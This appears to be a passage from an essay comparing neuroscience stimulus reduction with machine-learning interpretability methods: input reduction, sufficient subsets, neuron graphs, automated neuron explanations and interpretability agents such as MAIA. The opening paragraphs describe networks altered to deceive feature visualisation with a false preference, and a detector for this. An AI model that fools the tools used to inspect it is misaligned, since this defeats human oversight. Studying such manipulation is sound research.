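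Another method needed no classifier and relied on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added a component that stayed at zero for photographs and became active only when activation exceeded the level photographs reach. In one layer of another network, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. DiMattina and Zhang had described a similar problem with neurons, in which two models of a neuron agree throughout the tested range but make very different predictions beyond it.

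These networks were built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary ones. They reasoned that a good synthetic cat should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, but found that synthetic and natural images took largely different paths through each layer. Some difference is expected, since a synthetic image may exaggerate one feature and leave out the rest of the animal. But a researcher can't assume that a synthetic image shows how the network recognises real cats.

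Ponce and colleagues looked for photographs that resembled their evolved images. Doing the same for the synthetic image would expose the false donut preference, because the closest matches would be photographs of donuts, which would not activate the altered unit.

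## How does interpretability decide that an explanation is finished?

A unit in an artificial network doesn't tire or die, so researchers stop studying it when they judge that the evidence is good enough or that more would be too expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that testing one written explanation of a feature on 100 short passages costs only about 0.6 cents.

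The choice of material still limits what researchers find. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model, and on average 15 per cent of the features in one large sparse autoencoder never became active. When the text was closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 per cent were inactive. Most of the inactive features therefore respond to text that the first sample lacked. Similarly, some of the IT cells that Desimone's group recorded as unresponsive may have responded to objects that the group didn't show.

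### Deleting words until the answer changes

The closest relative of Tanaka's stimulus reduction is input reduction. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied it to networks that answer questions about a paragraph or a picture, or judge how two sentences are related. They defined the importance of a word xᵢ as

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ),

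where f(y | x) is the network's confidence in its answer y, given the input x. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Record the network's answer to the full input.
2. Estimate the importance of each remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word.
4. If the answer stays the same, go back to step 2. If it changes, restore the word and stop.

Feng and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the importance of every word at once, which physiologists can't do. They also tried up to five possible deletions at each step to find the shortest input that left the answer unchanged.

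In one example, a passage explained that Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs, and the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did", but the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions shrank to 2.3 words.

People did much worse on the reduced questions than on the full ones. On questions about paragraphs, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, although the network had answered all of these questions correctly in both forms. On questions about pictures, people's accuracy fell from 76 to 41 per cent. When they chose between a reduced question about a paragraph and one with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one only 54 per cent of the time.

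In another example, a paragraph described where two American football teams had trained, and the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word deleted was "Broncos", because removing it hardly affected the network's confidence, but without it nobody could tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the network had not been trained to give low confidence on meaningless inputs.

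A word's importance also depended on which other words remained. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Tanaka's method has the same weakness, because the features the experimenter removes first can determine which ones seem essential later.

Tanaka's critical features looked much more sensible than "did", partly because his laboratory used a stricter stopping rule. It kept a simplification only if the cell still responded maximally, whereas Feng and colleagues required only that the model give the same answer. In one case they accepted a fall in the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.71. Tanaka's experimenters also chose each simplification themselves and probably never tried one that looked senseless. The match between a pelican's beak and a face-preferring site suggests that TE cells might respond to odd fragments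 too.

Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to make them less confident about reduced inputs. Reduced questions about a paragraph grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" The retraining improved the network, but the more readable fragments come from the retrained network, so they can't explain how the original one worked.

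### Finding every sufficient part

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, set a numerical threshold before starting. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of parts S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the input with everything outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is the required confidence. They differed from Tanaka in two ways.

Their program kept deleting parts after the confidence fell below the threshold τ, until none were left. At each step it deleted the part whose loss lowered the confidence least. It then restored parts in reverse order until the confidence reached τ. For one handwritten 9, with τ = 0.7, stopping at the first fall would have left an unnecessarily large set of pixels. Further deletions brought the confidence back above the threshold, and the program found a much smaller set with a confidence of 0.704.

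After finding one sufficient subset, the program masked it and searched the rest of the input for another. It repeated this until the remaining input was no longer sufficient.

This would solve the problem of the hypothetical cell that fired at 20 spikes per second for A and B together or for C alone. If the program deletes A first, it finds C, masks C, and then finds A and B together. If it deletes C first, it finds A and B together and then C. Either way, it finds both answers, whereas Tanaka's procedure would report only one.

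However, the subsets can't share parts. If AB and BC were each sufficient but C alone was not, and the program found AB first, it would mask both A and B and miss BC. The program also can't find a better stimulus that was absent from the original input.

The method would be impractical for a living neuron. An image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and deleting them one by one takes 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 tests. At one image every three-quarters of a second, the tests would take 64 hours, even with each image shown only once.

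Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the method to networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks remained confident with 95 per cent of the pixels masked, although people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining 5 per cent. Carter and colleagues knew of Feng's work but reached a different explanation, concluding that these fragments contain real statistical patterns in the collection of photographs. They had trained new networks on images that kept only these pixels, and the new networks classified similarly masked test images almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole ones.

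This is good evidence that a fragment can be informative without making sense to people. But the pixels were selected using the original network, so their positions may have revealed its answer to the new networks. The patterns also differed between networks. One network classified its own fragments with 95 per cent accuracy, while three others reached only 26 to 29 per cent on the same fragments. Feng and colleagues found more agreement in language, where a second network gave the same answer to 81 per cent of the reduced sentences they tried.

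Researchers who stop reducing an input once what remains looks meaningful to them will miss patterns that the network responds to but people don't find meaningful. They may have a different problem if they continue to the smallest fragment that still produces the response, because they may end up describing an input that the network never receives in ordinary use.

### The shortest context that activates a neuron

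In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) adapted reduction to single neurons in a language model. For each neuron, they took the passages that activated it most and found the token in each where its activation peaked. Their program started with that token alone and added the preceding tokens one at a time, until the activation reached at least half its value in the full passage.

The program then tested which of the remaining tokens mattered and replaced those with plausible alternatives. If the activation stayed above half, it kept the new version as another example. This is similar to replacing part of an object instead of removing it, and it shows whether a neuron responds to only one word or to several.

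A fixed threshold of one half is more explicit than Tanaka's stopping rule, but it is lenient. If a neuron's activation is 10 in the full passage and 5 after three words, the program stops there, even if a fourth word would double the activation.

The program used the shortened examples to build a graph that predicts when the neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues tested each graph on ten passages that they had not used to build it. In the first layer, the graphs caught 84 per cent of the firings, and 67 per cent of the firings they predicted were real. In the sixth and last layer, these figures fell to 68 and 38 per cent. The test passages all came from the 20 that activated each neuron most, so even the first-layer result gives little evidence of how well the graphs describe weaker activations.

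The papers on input reduction, sufficient subsets and neuron graphs cite no recordings from V4 or IT, so interpretability researchers probably reinvented reduction. They ran into several of the same difficulties as the physiologists, including misleading paths and multiple sufficient features. Carter and colleagues went further than Tanaka's laboratory by building a search for alternatives into the method.

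### Scoring an explanation in words

A sentence such as "this neuron responds to days of the week" is easier to read than a list of fragments but harder to check. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to score such sentences automatically. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the smaller model GPT-2 XL:

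1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Most explanations scored poorly. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's summary, these explanations account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than explaining the neuron.

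In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations for precision, the share of described inputs that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of activating inputs that the explanation describes. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron became active. To measure recall, they collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation.

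The explanations were among the best available, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, but about a third of the inputs that the explanations described didn't activate the neuron at all.

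Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score came from five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages will include it only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed.

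Paulo and colleagues used a simpler test called detection, in which a language model reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, a related test, the model judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. An explanation that identifies the right words but leaves out their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both tests helps show what the explanation gets wrong.

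The result depends heavily on which passages the test includes. Suppose a feature responds most strongly to legal contracts and more weakly to other promises, and is active in 10,000 of a million passages. An explainer that sees only the 500 passages that activate it most strongly writes "legal contracts". Of the million passages, 1,650 concern contracts, and 1,500 of these activate the feature.

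| Test of "legal contracts" | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Predict activity in the 5 strongest passages and 5 random ones | 10 of 10 correct |
| Detect activity in 100 of the strongest passages and 100 inactive ones | 200 of 200 correct |
| Count the contract passages that activate the feature (precision) | 1,500 of 1,650 (91%) |
| Detect activity in 100 active passages of all strengths and 100 inactive ones | 115 of 200 correct |
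| Count the activating passages that concern contracts (recall) | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) |

The explanation looks excellent until the test includes weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues therefore tested explanations on ten active passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range, along with 100 inactive passages. They found the same weakness in real features, where explanations based only on top examples rejected inactive passages better but missed more of the weakly activating ones. How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the network uses the weak activations, which none of these tests measures.

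Showing the explainer examples from the whole range can cause the opposite problem, an explanation that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random inactive passages rarely contain "stop", so testing on them seldom reveals that the first explanation is too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead tests explanations on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. Desimone's group had used the same kind of control for their hand cell.

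Researchers can also test the scores themselves. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng start with a perfect explanation, make it much too general or much too specific, and see whether the score changes. Many common scores fail at least one of these checks. Scores also depend on choices in the pipeline, which dominate their variance according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). A rule such as "stop at 0.8" therefore means little unless the researcher also specifies the passages, the models and the prompts.

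### What makes an agent stop

A newer approach has a language model run the whole investigation. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues describe MAIA, which studies units in vision networks. It can retrieve the photographs that most activate a unit, generate new images from a description, and edit existing ones. MAIA forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, much as experimenters did with paper cutouts.

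MAIA continues "until it can answer the user query", and the model itself determines when it has reached that point. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* acknowledges that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis or reaches a conclusion from very little evidence. The researchers partly addressed the wrongful confirmation by using a separate instance of the language model to summarise the results.

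Later systems use various stopping rules. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version of MAIA that is instructed to stop "when confident" and prompted to conclude after 25 rounds. In *SAGE* (2025), one model proposes explanations, another writes text to test them, and a third analyses the activations. A fourth accepts, rejects or refines the explanations, and the loop can end when it accepts one. Different models therefore propose and judge the explanations, but a reviewer that sees only those tests can still miss whatever they left out. Text written to fit an explanation can show that the explanation is too broad, but it will rarely reveal an unrelated input that also activates the feature.

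*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by testing competing hypotheses on matched pairs of prompts, and can keep several interpretations if a feature has several meanings. A few rounds of revision were enough to improve on simpler methods. This is a good reason to expect quick gains, but it doesn't show that further rounds would find nothing.

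Revised explanations also need testing on fresh data, because luck inflates the best of many scores, as it does a neuron's best response. If an agent tries 20 explanations that are all 70 per cent accurate and tests each on a different sample of 100 passages, the best will score about 79 per cent. With a network, testing that explanation again on new passages takes very little effort.

The evaluation of MAIA did use new stimuli. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a fresh instance of GPT-4 read each explanation and wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. Another instance then used the explanation to choose the prompts most and least likely to activate the unit from a larger pool, and the researchers measured the unit's response to the resulting images. But this test took place after MAIA had finished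 and was not part of its stopping rule. It was also limited to images that the image generator could produce.

Restarting the search is just as easy, but the runs must not share information. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) saves successful revisions as reusable skills and applies them to later features. This makes the search more efficient, but it also lets one feature's explanation influence the next. Agreement between two runs that share these skills is weaker evidence than agreement between two evolutionary lineages that began with different random shapes.

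In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to study the parts of language models that work together on a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In each round, the agent examined the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. A run ended when the agent gave a final hypothesis and requested no more experiments, which took 4.5 rounds on average. The researchers repeated their analyses three times.

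The researchers averaged the results of the three runs and did not require them to agree before accepting an explanation. The agent did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once, so choosing its own experiments brought no consistent benefit on these tasks. A newer model might make better use of the experiments.

The comparison was also hard to interpret because Haklay and colleagues scored the agent by its agreement with published explanations. Claude appeared to have memorised the findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues. Several runs of the same model could therefore agree because the model had memorised the paper.

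The published explanations could be wrong too. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new passages that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose also testing whether components with similar descriptions can replace each other in the network, which requires no human answer. This test would catch a description shared by components with different functions, but two interchangeable components could pass with the same wrong description.
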